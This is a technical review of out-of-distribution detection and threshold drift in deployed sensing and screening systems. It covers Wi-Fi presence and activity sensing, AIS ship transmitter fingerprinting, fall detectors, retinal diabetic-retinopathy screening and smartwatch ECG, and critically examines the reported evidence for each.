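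A network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54, because the network could do its original task without the features that distinguish dogs from cats. In a broader test, a simple classifier still made errors after training on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information no real detector has. The features therefore lacked some of what distinguishes the two kinds of image. A very large network reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

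Familiar inputs can be ambiguous too. Photographs with several objects in them made the classifiers uncertain even though they came from the original collection, and uncertainty scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Training a network to be uncertain about a set of outside images improved detection on most of the tests with new classes, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions. That would be a bad tradeoff in the living room, where the classifier also has to handle the changes caused by the sofa.

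Other researchers think better definitions and tests can fix the approach. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) accepts that detectors react more to changed conditions than to new classes, so it takes the familiar and unfamiliar classes from the same collection to minimize differences in conditions. *COOkeD* (2025) defines the task as finding only new classes, and counts known classes under changed conditions as familiar because the classifier should be able to handle them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for identifying the kind of change, since some inputs need to be cleaned up and others discarded.

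These proposals would make test results easier to interpret, and HOOD's use of new rooms for both groups is a good example in sensing. They don't resolve the objection about missing features, which applies however carefully someone chooses the test images. The assumption in *COOkeD* is also risky for Wi-Fi, where a new home or device can make most labels wrong. A sensing benchmark would need known and unknown classes under both familiar and changed conditions, with a record of which labels were right.

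Detectors can still work despite Li and colleagues' criticism. Rise and HOOD performed well on the changes their designers tested, and Li and colleagues agree that training on many more classes generally helps. They consider an extra "anything else" class the most natural solution, provided that its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that come later. In their test, a network trained with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else" also rejected bottles and cans, but it failed to reject hamsters and mice, which were closer to porcupines, one of its known classes.

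This may suit a living room better than a road, because fewer kinds of things move around in it. An installer could record dogs, cats, fans and robot vacuum cleaners, but a crawling grandchild might still get the wrong label.

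## Rejection thresholds that go out of date

A rejection score can keep ranking inputs correctly while its threshold stops working. Suppose 20 familiar windows from the living room score 1 to 20, and every unfamiliar window scores above 30. A threshold of 19.5 rejects one familiar window in 20. A few weeks later, small changes in the room and equipment have raised every familiar score by 5. The familiar windows now score 6 to 25, which is still below all the unfamiliar ones, so the AUROC is still 1.0. But the same threshold now rejects six familiar windows in 20.

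### Ship transmitters at the Bosphorus

Ships under way use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their position, course and identity number by radio every 2 to 10 seconds. AIS doesn't verify the identity number, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can pose as another ship. In *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether an RF fingerprinting system could expose such transmitters days after learning the real ones.

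One fixed receiver at the Bosphorus recorded ships' transmissions over 13 days in September 2026. A network learned to identify 35 ships from the first two days of recordings. The main test used transmissions recorded at least ten days later from the same 35 enrolled ships and 32 others. The network's input was a 10.7-millisecond stretch from the middle of each transmission, or burst, and didn't include the ship's identity number.

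The detector works like this:

1. It adds up the distances from the new burst's features to those of the ten nearest training bursts.
2. It compares the total with the totals for 5,825 bursts from enrolled ships that the network didn't train on. The tail probability p is the share of those bursts with a larger total, so an unusual burst has a small p.
3. It updates a running sum, g = max(0, g + ln(α/p)), with α = 0.095.
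4. It raises an alarm if g reaches a threshold h within 50 bursts. Otherwise it starts again from zero.

A burst adds to the sum if its p is below 0.095 and subtracts from it if p is higher:

| Burst | p | ln(0.095/p) | Running sum g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −1.84 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −1.15 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2.25 | 3.30 |

Without the floor at zero, a long run of ordinary bursts would build up a large negative sum, which later unusual bursts would have to cancel.

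At a false alarm rate of 5%, the running sum of evidence caught 85.3% of the 50-burst sequences from unknown ships, compared with 65.9% for a detector that reacted to single bursts. It typically needed about 16 bursts, which took half a minute to three minutes. But it can't make up for poor features. When the researchers replaced their network with their own version of GLFormer, a published ship identifier, the AUROC fell from 0.956 to at most 0.849.

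### The old threshold after ten days

If conditions haven't changed, a genuine ship's p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average of −ln p is then 1, and the average step of the running sum is:

ln 0.095 + 1 = −1.354

Abdul Razak and colleagues measured an average step of −1.352 when they split the bursts of one session at random, and −0.74 after at least ten days. Bursts from genuine ships still moved the sum towards zero, but only about half as strongly, so chance runs of unusual bursts reached the threshold more often.

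Most of this change didn't take ten days:

| Time between training and test | Average step for genuine ships | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of one session | −1.35 | 0.986 |
| At least half an hour | −0.87 | 0.962 |
| About 5 days | −0.82 | 0.935 |
| At least 10 days | −0.74 | 0.956 |

In the random split, 91% of the test bursts came within a minute of a training burst from the same ship. The close match with theory therefore depended on the kind of leakage that also inflates Wi-Fi scores, and a threshold based on such a split could be out of date within hours. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the ships and networks differ, and the five-day test had only nine enrolled ships.

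When Abdul Razak and colleagues tested the same five networks on both dates, the AUROC fell only from 0.967 to 0.956, a difference small enough to be chance. But the threshold they had set to give 5% false alarms in the first session gave 20.9% after ten days.

They then refreshed the threshold without retraining the network. They took the first quarter of the enrolled ships' later bursts, which arrived within 4.7 hours, and weighted every ship equally. They chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the 50-burst sequences raised an alarm. On the traffic that followed, the new threshold gave 5.3% false alarms and detected 88.8% of the sequences from unknown ships. The false alarm rate ranged from 3.0% to 9.2% across the five networks. Using only the first tenth of the later bursts gave a higher threshold, with 2.2% false alarms and 71.4% detection.

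This is good evidence that recent genuine traffic can repair a threshold without any examples of attacks. But a 5.3% false alarm rate is still high. A ship sends 50 bursts in about two to eight minutes, so 20 genuine ships under way would together cause about one false alarm in that time. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector would catch only about 64% of the unknown sequences, even with a threshold chosen on the test data.

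Theory gives a far more optimistic picture. A published formula puts a lower limit on the average number of bursts before a false alarm, provided the bursts are independent and conditions match the calibration data:

| Threshold h | Theoretical minimum | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4 | 21,000 bursts | About 108 bursts |
| 38.7 | More than 100 trillion bursts | About 433 bursts |

At one burst every two seconds, 100 trillion bursts would take more than six million years, and 433 take 14 minutes.

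Raising the threshold from 11.4 to 38.7 multiplies the theoretical interval by billions, but it multiplied the measured interval by only four. This is probably because a few genuine ships have a positive average step after ten days. Their sums would climb steadily, so they would take about 3.4 times as long to reach a threshold 3.4 times as high. This explanation fits the results for individual ships, where sequences from the worst enrolled ship scored higher than those from unknown ships about a quarter of the time.

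The missed detections were also concentrated in a few ships. Of the 31 unknown ships with enough data, 27 had an AUROC of at least 0.9, while the two worst had 0.58 and 0.64. Two of the four ships that were hardest to detect had also been the hardest in recordings from about a day earlier. Updating the threshold can't separate ships whose transmitters produce similar signals.

Another approach is to train the network to ignore when a burst was recorded, so that its features don't drift. Mild versions of this training made no clear difference, while strong versions cut the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.77, although accuracy on the enrolled ships stayed at 99%. Abdul Razak and colleagues explain that different ships transmitted at different times during the two-day session, so removing information about time also removed information about identity.

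The refresh depends on recent traffic being genuine, but the system can judge that only by identity numbers, which an attacker can fake. With 35 ships counting equally, each contributes 2.9% of the total. If an impostor replaced one ship throughout the refresh period, its alarms could use up more than half of the 5% allowance. Two could exceed it, and the threshold would rise until some of their sequences passed. The researchers didn't measure this. They suggest refreshing only on ships that somebody has confirmed by sight or through a port authority, or comparing the thresholds from repeated refreshes. The first check could miss a slowly failing receiver, because the signals received from confirmed ships would drift too, and the threshold would rise to accommodate the fault.

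### An enrolled ship with another ship's identity

The open-set test can't detect an enrolled ship that uses another enrolled ship's identity number. It only checks whether the transmitter resembles any enrolled ship, and this one does. A claimed-identity test instead measures the distance to the training bursts of the ship named in the message:

| Transmitter | Identity it claims | AUROC, open-set test | AUROC, claimed-identity test | Caught by claimed-identity test |
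|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled ship | Another enrolled ship, at random | 0.500 | 0.991 | 98.4% |
| Enrolled ship | The enrolled ship it most resembles | 0.500 | 0.984 | 93.5% |
| Unknown ship | An enrolled ship, at random | 0.956 | 0.989 | 97.9% |
| Unknown ship | The enrolled ship it most resembles | 0.956 | 0.944 | 58.0% |

The last row shows why an operator can't simply replace the open-set test, which caught 88.8% of unknown ships whatever identity they claimed. Abdul Razak and colleagues recommend running both tests but haven't evaluated them together. With false alarm rates of 5.3% and 4.9%, the two tests together could wrongly flag up to about 10% of genuine sequences.

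These results come from real transmitters with false identity numbers and do not cover attackers who imitate another ship's hardware distortions. Each test sequence came from a single transmitter. In a real attack, the genuine ship might be transmitting at the same time, and its bursts would dilute the evidence.

The network could also have recognised ships by their position and course, which were part of its input. To test this, the researchers retrained it on the last part of each burst, which contains neither. The AUROC was 0.873, compared with 0.891 for an equally short stretch that contained them, so message content explains little of the result.

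### A new receiver

A receiver adds its own distortions to every signal, so replacing it can shift all the fingerprints at once. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation*, studied this with public recordings of Wi-Fi transmitters. Their main test had 37 known transmitters and 77 unknown ones, which the system had to reject on a receiver it hadn't originally been trained on.

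The system rejected a signal if its softmax confidence fell below a threshold, which Yao and colleagues set to accept 80% of known signals on the old receiver. They also retrained the network with 20 labelled signals per known device from the new receiver. One version pulled signals from the same device together, whichever receiver had recorded them. The full version, CRODA-ST, also removed information about the receiver and made the confidence less sensitive to small disturbances.

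The old threshold should have rejected about 20% of known signals on the new receiver, but it rejected 37.7% with the simpler version and 25.0% with CRODA-ST. It accepted only 1.4% and 0.75% of signals from unknown devices, respectively, so the errors mainly affected legitimate users. The CRODA-ST threshold was fragile partly because it was so high, averaging 0.9936. If the model's confidence in a known device drops slightly, from 0.995 to 0.990, the system rejects the device.

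The ranking got worse as well. This table gives the share of unknown signals that each method accepts when a separate threshold for each receiver accepts 90% of known signals:

| Method | Unknown accepted, old receiver | Unknown accepted, new receiver | Accuracy on known devices, new receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 25.7% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| MeDAE, an autoencoder | 2.7% | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| DANN with distance-based rejection | 21.2% | 29.7% | 90.1% |
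| CRODA-ST | 2.6% | 4.7% | 90.9% |

DANN was nearly as accurate as CRODA-ST on known devices but accepted six times as many unknown signals, so a model that identifies known devices well may still be poor at rejecting unknown ones. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer*, found a similar gap with low-power LoRa devices, where accuracy was 91.1% but the AUROC for detecting unknown devices was only just over 0.72.

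CRODA-ST's performance also depends on the receiver pair. Across ten pairs, the share of unknown signals accepted at the 90% setting ranged from 4.7% in the main test to 28.2%. Yao and colleagues reported false rejections under the old threshold only for the main pair, so the rate may be higher than 25.0% for harder pairs.

The threshold comes entirely from the old receiver, so an impostor on the new one can't raise it. An impostor can still corrupt the 20 labelled signals collected for each device. If one is present when someone registers a device, the network learns the wrong fingerprint under that device's name. An engineer could set a new threshold using labelled signals from the new receiver, but these would have to be signals the network hadn't trained on, because it fits its training signals more closely than new ones.

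### Learning the empty room again

A presence detector can avoid storing what a person looks like and learn the empty room instead. Khamaisi, Sigg and Rodrigues (2026), in *OpenCSI*, placed eight inexpensive Wi-Fi boards around a room, giving 56 one-way links. Each link learns its average amplitude μ and the standard deviation σ while the room is empty. It then converts every new amplitude A into:

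z = |A − μ|/σ

Dividing by σ removes differences in gain between chips. A classifier trained in a living room and tested in a robotics laboratory, or the other way round, had an F1 score of about 0.98. With ordinary normalisation, the scores were 0.87 and 0.92. The method works only for detecting whether a room is occupied, because dividing by σ removes information needed to separate still people from moving ones. The method also doesn't remove differences in noise, and a classifier trained in an office with noisier chips had an F1 score of only 0.52 in the laboratory.

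An outdated baseline badly degrades occupancy detection. When the laboratory system used the living room's baseline, its F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.25, and it classified the empty laboratory as occupied almost every time. Thirty seconds of new data from the empty laboratory restored the original score.

OpenCSI gives each baseline a maturity score and can withhold its output when the score drops below about 0.65. The score is the product of four factors: the time since the last quiet period, the number of quiet samples, the SNR and the packet rate. None of them compares the baseline with the current room, so all four can stay high if someone moves the sofa just after a quiet period. The formula therefore doesn't support Khamaisi and colleagues' broad claim that the system avoids silent failure because the score falls within seconds when a baseline goes out of date. The threshold also needs adjusting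 for each site, since the office's score had reached only 0.62 after five minutes of normal calibration.

The method assumes a quiet room is empty, and it treats all data from the first two minutes of the initial calibration as quiet. Suppose a link's amplitude is 10 when the living room is empty and 11 when the man is in his chair, with σ = 0.2. Normally, his presence gives z = 5. If he is asleep in the chair during those first two minutes, the system learns μ = 11. His presence then gives z = 0, and the room looks occupied only after he leaves.

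Later updates depend on how steady the signal is, but a person lying still on the floor may also produce a steady signal. The system could then gradually learn to treat the person as part of the empty room. Khamaisi and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk with an open door or moved furniture.

### Retraining after an alarm

Elnashar ran a neural receiver and a conventional one continuously in parallel. *VERITAS* (Soltani, Löhning and Chowdhury, 2025) starts the conventional receiver only when a monitor detects a change in the radio channel.

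The monitor is a separate network that examines pilots, which are symbols the receiver already knows. If it flags them as unfamiliar, VERITAS counts how many bits from the neural receiver and from the conventional receiver have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. It assumes that the receiver with more of these uncertain bits makes more errors. In one example, 15% of the neural receiver's bits were uncertain, compared with 0.13% of the conventional receiver's, and the neural receiver did make more errors. VERITAS would then retrain the neural receiver and the monitor.

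In simulated 5G channels, the monitor detected about 97% to 99% of harmful changes in the type of channel or the transmitter's speed. It was much worse at detecting when echoes became more spread out in time. At its most sensitive setting, it flagged 61% of inputs with one unfamiliar amount of spread and 78% with another, but also about 20% of familiar inputs. A less sensitive setting cut these false alarms to between 4% and 6%, but detection fell to 38% and 60%.

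Comparing uncertain bits picked the better receiver for 86% to 95% of radio frames, depending on what had changed. Most mistakes happened when the receivers had similar error rates, so choosing the wrong one did little harm. But at one combination of speed and noise, the comparison wrongly picked the neural receiver for every frame, which made 1.4 more errors per hundred bits than the other receiver. Soltani and colleagues consider this loss small, but its effect would depend on how many errors the link could correct.

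The comparison is unreliable when a receiver is confidently wrong, as in the silent failure that Elnashar found. VERITAS might then indicate that no retraining is needed.

Retraining also requires signals whose transmitted bits are known. Soltani and colleagues assume that about 300 frames, or three seconds of signal, would be enough, but they tested only the monitor and the comparison, not the retrained receiver. Even successful retraining could hide a fault. If a damaged antenna caused the change, the receiver would learn to work around the damage, and the retrained monitor would treat the damaged signal as familiar. A technician would learn of the fault only if the system kept a record of the first alarm.

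### Adapting without labels

Nobody supplies known bits or labels in a home, so test-time adaptation updates a classifier using only the unlabelled data it receives in use. *WiTTA-Bench* compares 20 such methods for Wi-Fi activity recognition. Ten update the classifier as each batch arrives, and the other ten make repeated passes over a complete unlabelled dataset from the new conditions.

TENT is one of the simplest batch-by-batch methods. It changes a few hundred scaling values inside the network to reduce the entropy of its predictions, −Σ p ln p. A prediction of 60% walking and 40% sitting might become 90% and 10%. This helps if walking was right, but if sitting was right, the update makes the classifier more confident in its mistake. The method therefore relies on the classifier's top guess usually being right, which is a poor assumption after a large domain shift.

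The benchmark's new dataset has seven people performing seven activities in three rooms. Without adaptation, accuracy was about 99% in the training room and 20% to 43% in another room, compared with 14% for guessing. These are some of the results:

| Training room and test room | No adaptation | TENT | SAR | CoTTA | SHOT++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar room to lounge | 42.9% | 52.2% | 19.8% | 51.7% | 91.4% |
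| Exhibition space to seminar room | 38.6% | 37.7% | 47.0% | 15.4% | 86.6% |
| Exhibition space to lounge | 35.1% | 31.6% | 33.2% | 16.0% | 71.3% |

SAR, which ignores very uncertain predictions, more than halved the accuracy in one transfer and raised it in another. CoTTA randomly restores some of the original weights to limit drift, but in two of these transfers its accuracy was close to chance. In the last row, all ten batch-by-batch methods did worse than no adaptation.

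SHOT++, which makes repeated passes over the new data, raised accuracy by 36 to 48 points across the six room changes. It gained only 3 to 6 points on an older dataset with 30 people and 12 activities, so the large gains may depend on something particular to the newer dataset.

SHOT++ also trains the model to make each prediction confidently while spreading its predictions across all the classes. That suits the benchmark, where every activity occurs equally often. If the man in the living room sits for 80% of the day, this training could change correct "sitting" labels to other activities.

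Changing the Wi-Fi card was harder still. Accuracy without adaptation was 15.5% in one direction and 14.2% in the other, about the same as guessing. The best adaptation methods raised it to only 31.7% and 44.6%.

The engineer also has to choose how fast the classifier adapts. With the smallest batches, PETAL, another batch-by-batch method, averaged about 35% accuracy across changed conditions at a slow learning rate and 14% at the fastest one tested. Without labels, the engineer can't tell which setting helps. *WiFi-TTA-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark, explicitly scores the harm from adaptation.

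Designers can get better results when they know what is drifting. *RFF-TTA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) models how phone transmitters' fingerprints change over time, including changes in carrier frequency. The method raised average recognition performance by about 7.8% without labels or retraining.

An unknown class is especially dangerous for a classifier that trains on its own predictions. If the dog's movements look like walking, TENT will make the classifier more confident in that label. Ignoring uncertain predictions won't prevent this when the wrong prediction is already confident. *DATTA* (Strohmayer, Sterzinger and colleagues, 2026) combines adaptation with random resetting of weights, which may limit the damage from a brief disturbance, but a dog that lives in the house would supply new misleading examples after every reset.

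## What field deployments found

Origin Research, a US company, has put a Wi-Fi motion detector on more than 10 million home routers and 100 million smart light bulbs. *Scaling WiFi Sensing to Millions of Commodity Devices for Ubiquitous Home Monitoring* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and the problems the company met in real homes.

The detector doesn't learn what an empty room looks like. It measures the channel's power G = |H|² 100 times a second and calculates how closely each measurement follows the one before it:

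φ = (average of G(t) · G(t − Δt) − μ²)/σ²

Here μ is the average power, σ² is its variance and Δt is the time between measurements. In a still room the power varies only because of noise, which is unrelated from one measurement to the next, so φ is close to zero. A moving body changes the power gradually, so φ rises. The software reports motion when φ exceeds a threshold that is the same in every home.

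Moving the sofa affects this detector less than it affects most of the classifiers in earlier sections. The move changes the average power, but the formula subtracts the average, so no stored baseline goes out of date. However, the detector gives very little information. It can't tell sitting from lying down, and anything that moves can set it off.

### Ten million routers, fifteen homes

The number of routers shows that the system can run on ordinary hardware. It provides little evidence of how often the system is right, because nobody records what happens in those homes.

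The main accuracy figure, 92.61%, comes from a prototype that the company ran for over two years in 15 homes in 11 US states, using 280 devices. Zhu and colleagues call it "accuracy" in their summary, but elsewhere they describe it as the detection rate for human motion. A detection rate alone doesn't establish accuracy, because a detector that always reported motion would have a rate of 100%. They give no matching false alarm rate and no results for individual homes.

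Fifteen homes are also too few to reliably reveal a problem that affects a minority of households. If the system works badly in one home in ten, a random sample of 15 has about a one in five chance of including none of the affected homes. Across 10 million homes, the same problem would affect a million.

### Dogs, robot vacuums and fans

Pets caused many of the false alarms. The company first tried ignoring small movements and filtering by speed, but a small dog can run as fast as a person walks. It then added a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, to decide whether the moving thing is human. The classifier uses 13 features of the movement, including stride length, the time each stride takes and how much the speed varies. People walk on two legs and pets on four, while a robot vacuum moves at a steady speed until it hits something.

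Zhu and colleagues tested this classifier with 84 days of recordings from seven homes, cut into 2.4 million six-second windows. The homes had five dogs, four cats, robot vacuums and fans. They trained the classifier on six homes and tested it on the seventh without any adjustment, repeating this for each home. On average, the false alarm rate for non-human movement fell from 63.1% to 8.4%, and accuracy at telling people from other things rose from 37.9% to 90.4%.

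Holding out a whole home is a strong test because it keeps near-copies of the test windows out of the training data. The result is good evidence that the same features work in homes with different layouts, at least for two broad classes.

The starting false alarm rate of 63.1% is less informative, because it probably reflects the mix of recordings. If the system treated all movement as human before the company added the classifier, its accuracy would equal the share of test windows that contained a person. Its accuracy was 37.9%, and the false alarm rate is close to the remaining 62.1%. A home with one cat that rarely moves would start from a much lower false alarm rate.

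The study doesn't report how often the classifier mistakes people for pets, which the daughter would want to know about her father, but its other figures give a rough range. The classifier was 90.4% accurate, so it mislabeled 9.6% of windows. If the 8.4% is a share of all windows, the other 1.2% are windows where it mistook a person for something else, or about 3% of the windows with people. If the 8.4% is a share of the non-human windows, it amounts to only about 5.2% of all windows, and the classifier missed about 12% of the windows with people.

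The company foresaw these nuisances and included dogs, cats, vacuums and fans in the training data. Only the test homes were new to the classifier, so the test measured classification, not open-set rejection. The classifier labels every moving thing either "human" or "non-human", so a curtain blowing above a heater might be labeled human, while an old man shuffling behind a walking frame might not, because his stride is short and irregular. To test rejection, the researchers could have left fans out of the training data and checked whether the system treated a fan as unfamiliar. The "non-human" class works much like the "anything else" class that Li and colleagues recommend, and it too depends on whether the training examples resemble what the system encounters later.

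Zhu and colleagues also observed that when a person and a pet move in the same area, the person's movement dominates and the system still detects it. This would prevent a dog from hiding a person, but they give no figures for it.

With ten devices connected, the classifier pushed a router's processor use to 90.6%, so the company runs it on a remote server. If the internet connection fails, motion detection continues, but the router presumably can't distinguish a dog from an intruder.

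### One minute at installation

Before turning on sensing, a user can run a one-minute quality check by walking near the device for 30 seconds and then standing still for 30. The software rates packet timing, amplitude stability, motion detection and recognition of the walker as human, then combines these into a score from 0 to 100. Devices that scored above 60 generally lost fewer than 10% of packets and were 80% accurate at both detecting motion and recognising people. All ten popular device types the researchers tested passed.

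The score can help find a poor chip or a badly placed device. In an office test, signals got much worse beyond about 10 m from the router, and a device 18.7 m away lost its connection. But the score describes only a single minute, so it no longer applies if someone later puts the smart speaker behind the television.

The system also filters out low-quality data while it runs, which should catch heavy packet loss. It can't repeat the accuracy test on its own, because the test needs someone to walk and stand still on request. The test also doesn't include dogs, so a device that labelled every movement as human could do well on it.

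The other safeguard combines the classifier's decisions from successive windows, and from several receivers if the home has them, into a level from 0 to 99. The software sends an alert only if this level passes a threshold, and the app shows users the level as a "confidence level".

Zhu and colleagues don't report whether alerts at level 90 were right 90% of the time, so we can't treat the level as a probability. It measures agreement among votes, which is strong evidence only if the votes' errors are mostly independent. Suppose each window from a dog has an 8.4% chance of being mistaken for a human. If the errors were independent, the chance of mistaking six or more of ten windows would be about one in 18,000. But if a dog's unusual stride nearly always looks human, nearly all ten votes will be wrong, and the level will be close to 99.

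Voting across windows removes brief mistakes, but it may not correct errors after a domain shift, because a lasting change in the room can affect every window in the same way. The study gives no false alarm rate with voting turned on, so it isn't clear how much voting helps even under ordinary conditions.

### Eighty nights of sleep

Researchers can get ground truth in a home by installing a second sensor. Ali, Alloulah and colleagues recorded five graduate students sleeping in their own apartments for 80 nights (*On Goodness of WiFi based Monitoring of Vital Signs in the Wild*, 2020). A Wi-Fi receiver near the bed tracked breathing and movement, and in four of the apartments a bedside radar also tracked both for comparison.

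The Wi-Fi software detected movement much as an out-of-distribution (OOD) score is used to detect unfamiliar inputs. It modelled how the signal varied while the sleeper was only breathing, measured each new sample's Mahalanobis distance from that baseline, and treated several distant samples in a row as movement.

On a typical night, the software reported movement about 20 times when the radar showed a person lying still and breathing. These false events totaled less than 10 minutes on an average night, but more than an hour on one night. Ali and colleagues attribute them to other residents, for example someone getting up for a glass of water. This is plausible, since Wi-Fi passes through walls and the radar pointed at the bed, but the study had no separate record of what the other residents were doing.

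They argue that the false events aren't a technical limitation of Wi-Fi sensing, because the movements really happened. That defence is fair for a motion detector but weaker for a sleep monitor, because their software uses movement to decide whether the sleeper is awake. A restless housemate could therefore make someone else's sleep look worse than it was.

Errors in breathing rate were harder to notice. The median error over a night was 1.19 breaths per minute, but in some periods the error was more than 5, probably because the sleeper had changed position. The software still produced a rate during those periods.

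The breathing signal disappeared into the noise about twice an hour on average. Most of these gaps were short, but those longer than five minutes lasted 6.4 minutes on average. The researchers counted a gap as a failure of the Wi-Fi system only if the radar could still detect breathing. A family without radar couldn't check this, and a missing signal might mean that the sleeper had rolled over, left the bed or stopped breathing. Ali and colleagues conclude that the system is good enough to follow trends at home but may not be accurate enough for medical use.

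### Falls that nobody reported

Falls are rare, so even a long trial may record very few. *Radar-Based Fall Detection for Assisted Living* (2026) explains that many radar fall detectors are therefore trained and tested on scripted falls by young volunteers or mannequins. Such tests include too few slow collapses and faints, which may be the kinds of falls elderly people have.

A field trial can still measure false alarms. *TaFall* (2026) describes a fall detector that uses a cheap, low-resolution heat sensor. The detector caught 98.3% of falls staged by volunteers aged 20 to 39. The researchers then ran it for 27 days in three bedrooms and a living room across two elderly care facilities, counting a fall only if the classifier gave it a probability above 95%.

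The false alarm rate was 0.00126%. The sensor can produce 20 images a second, so if the rate is per image and someone is always in view, it amounts to about 22 false alarms per room per day. If the system makes one decision per second and the rate is per decision, it amounts to about one a day. A count of false alarms per day would have been much more useful to the staff.

Many of the false alarms had causes that a laboratory test would miss. One person wore a backpack that blocked the heat from their upper body, so the detector classified their legs as the whole person. Another got out of bed and walked out of view, and the detector classified the warm patch they left behind as a body.

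A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but can also make the system miss real falls. The trial measured the reduction in false alarms but not the number of missed falls. It also didn't measure whether predictions with confidence above 95% were right at least 95% of the time.

Missed falls are hard to count because the usual records are incomplete. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* tested a camera system with people who had Parkinson's disease or similar conditions. Over 267 days of observation, the researchers documented 74 falls in view of the cameras. The AI system detected 39 of them, and the facilities' reports included only 21.

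A company that used the staff reports as ground truth would have missed 53 of the 74 falls. It might also have counted some correct alerts as false alarms, because no report existed to confirm them.

With better records, the trial could measure both missed falls and false alerts. About 45% of the system's alerts were correct, which implies 47 false alerts. After the researchers updated the system partway through, it detected 23 of 34 falls, up from 16 of 40. The published percentages imply that false alerts also rose, from about 15 in 122 days to 32 in 145 days, which the detection figures alone would not have shown.

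### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

A system that rejects poor inputs can avoid silent failure but still cause problems. Google found this in Thailand when it tested an AI system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a diabetes complication that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at 11 clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020).

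The MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, and that a result could take ten weeks. Google's AI was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

To protect that accuracy, the system rejected photographs below a set quality. The developers had trained it on high-quality scans, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

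Each rejection meant the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs they believed showed healthy eyes, and some spent time retaking or editing them.

Slow connections added to the delays. Uploading each image took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

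The quality gate withheld a diagnosis when the photograph might not support one, as its designers intended, but every rejection automatically became a referral. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Emma Beede of Google describes how the team changed this during the study. Eye specialists began reviewing the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records and deciding whether a referral was necessary. The gate still rejected the same images, but fewer patients had to make an unnecessary trip.

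The system itself did well in a larger trial at nine Thai clinics from December 2018 to March 2020. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports that it detected 91.4% of cases that threatened vision, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked every image as a precaution. Of the trial's 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred because of disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images.

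### Checking the system after installation

Google and its partners later used the system to screen more than 600,000 patients in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of a kind missing from the Wi-Fi deployment. About every three months, the researchers randomly sampled roughly 400 images from all those the system had processed, and three ophthalmologists graded each one.

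Among gradable images, the system identified 97.0% of severe cases. It classified the other four cases as moderate, so those patients still got a referral. The audit covered 4,537 images and left out those the three graders couldn't agree on, so it may have excluded some of the hardest cases.

The system still called 20.9% of images ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists, so the ophthalmologists could have graded at least 37% of the images it rejected. It rejected images from 32.5% of patients over 60 but only 14.9% of younger patients, possibly because older people are more likely to have cataracts and their pupils open less fully.

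Wi-Fi companies would find such an audit harder to copy. An ophthalmologist can grade a photograph years after a nurse took it, but nobody can tell from a table of CSI whether a man was sitting or lying down. The company would have to record what people were doing at the time, with a second sensor or by asking the people in the house.

### Too strict or too lenient

Other retinal systems show how widely quality gates differ:

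| System | What it rejected | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Images from 25.5% of patients | RetCAD, another system, advised excluding one or both eyes in about 7% of the same patients |
| AI-3 | 4 of 686 eyes | Human graders rejected 50 |

*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* compared IDx-DR and RetCAD on 1,716 patients. IDx-DR gave no result for the images it rejected, whereas RetCAD gave a score even when it advised against using the image. A busy clinic could easily use that score and ignore the advice.

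AI-3's gate had the opposite problem of being too lenient. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* found that it recognised only 8% of the eyes that people considered ungradable. The system also detected only 26.5% of cases of diabetic macular edema, a swelling that can damage central vision. The gate may not have caused those misses, but it gave the clinic almost no warning of them.

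The readings that smartwatches reject when checking the heart's rhythm may come from the people who most need a diagnosis. These watches record an electrocardiogram (ECG) and look for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The meta-analysis *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* found that 15% of readings were inconclusive. One reason is that the software doesn't classify heart rates above 150 beats a minute on the Apple Watch or 100 on the Withings ScanWatch, and atrial fibrillation often makes the heart beat fast.

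*Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* checked 1,093 recordings from patients who had been treated for atrial fibrillation. When the watch reported atrial fibrillation, experts agreed 96% of the time. But it left 31.3% of the recordings unclassified, including 119 that it labelled only "high heart rate". Experts found atrial fibrillation in 68 of those 119 (57.1%). Patients were more likely to send in worrying or inconclusive recordings than normal ones, so the share of unclassified recordings would probably be lower in everyday use.

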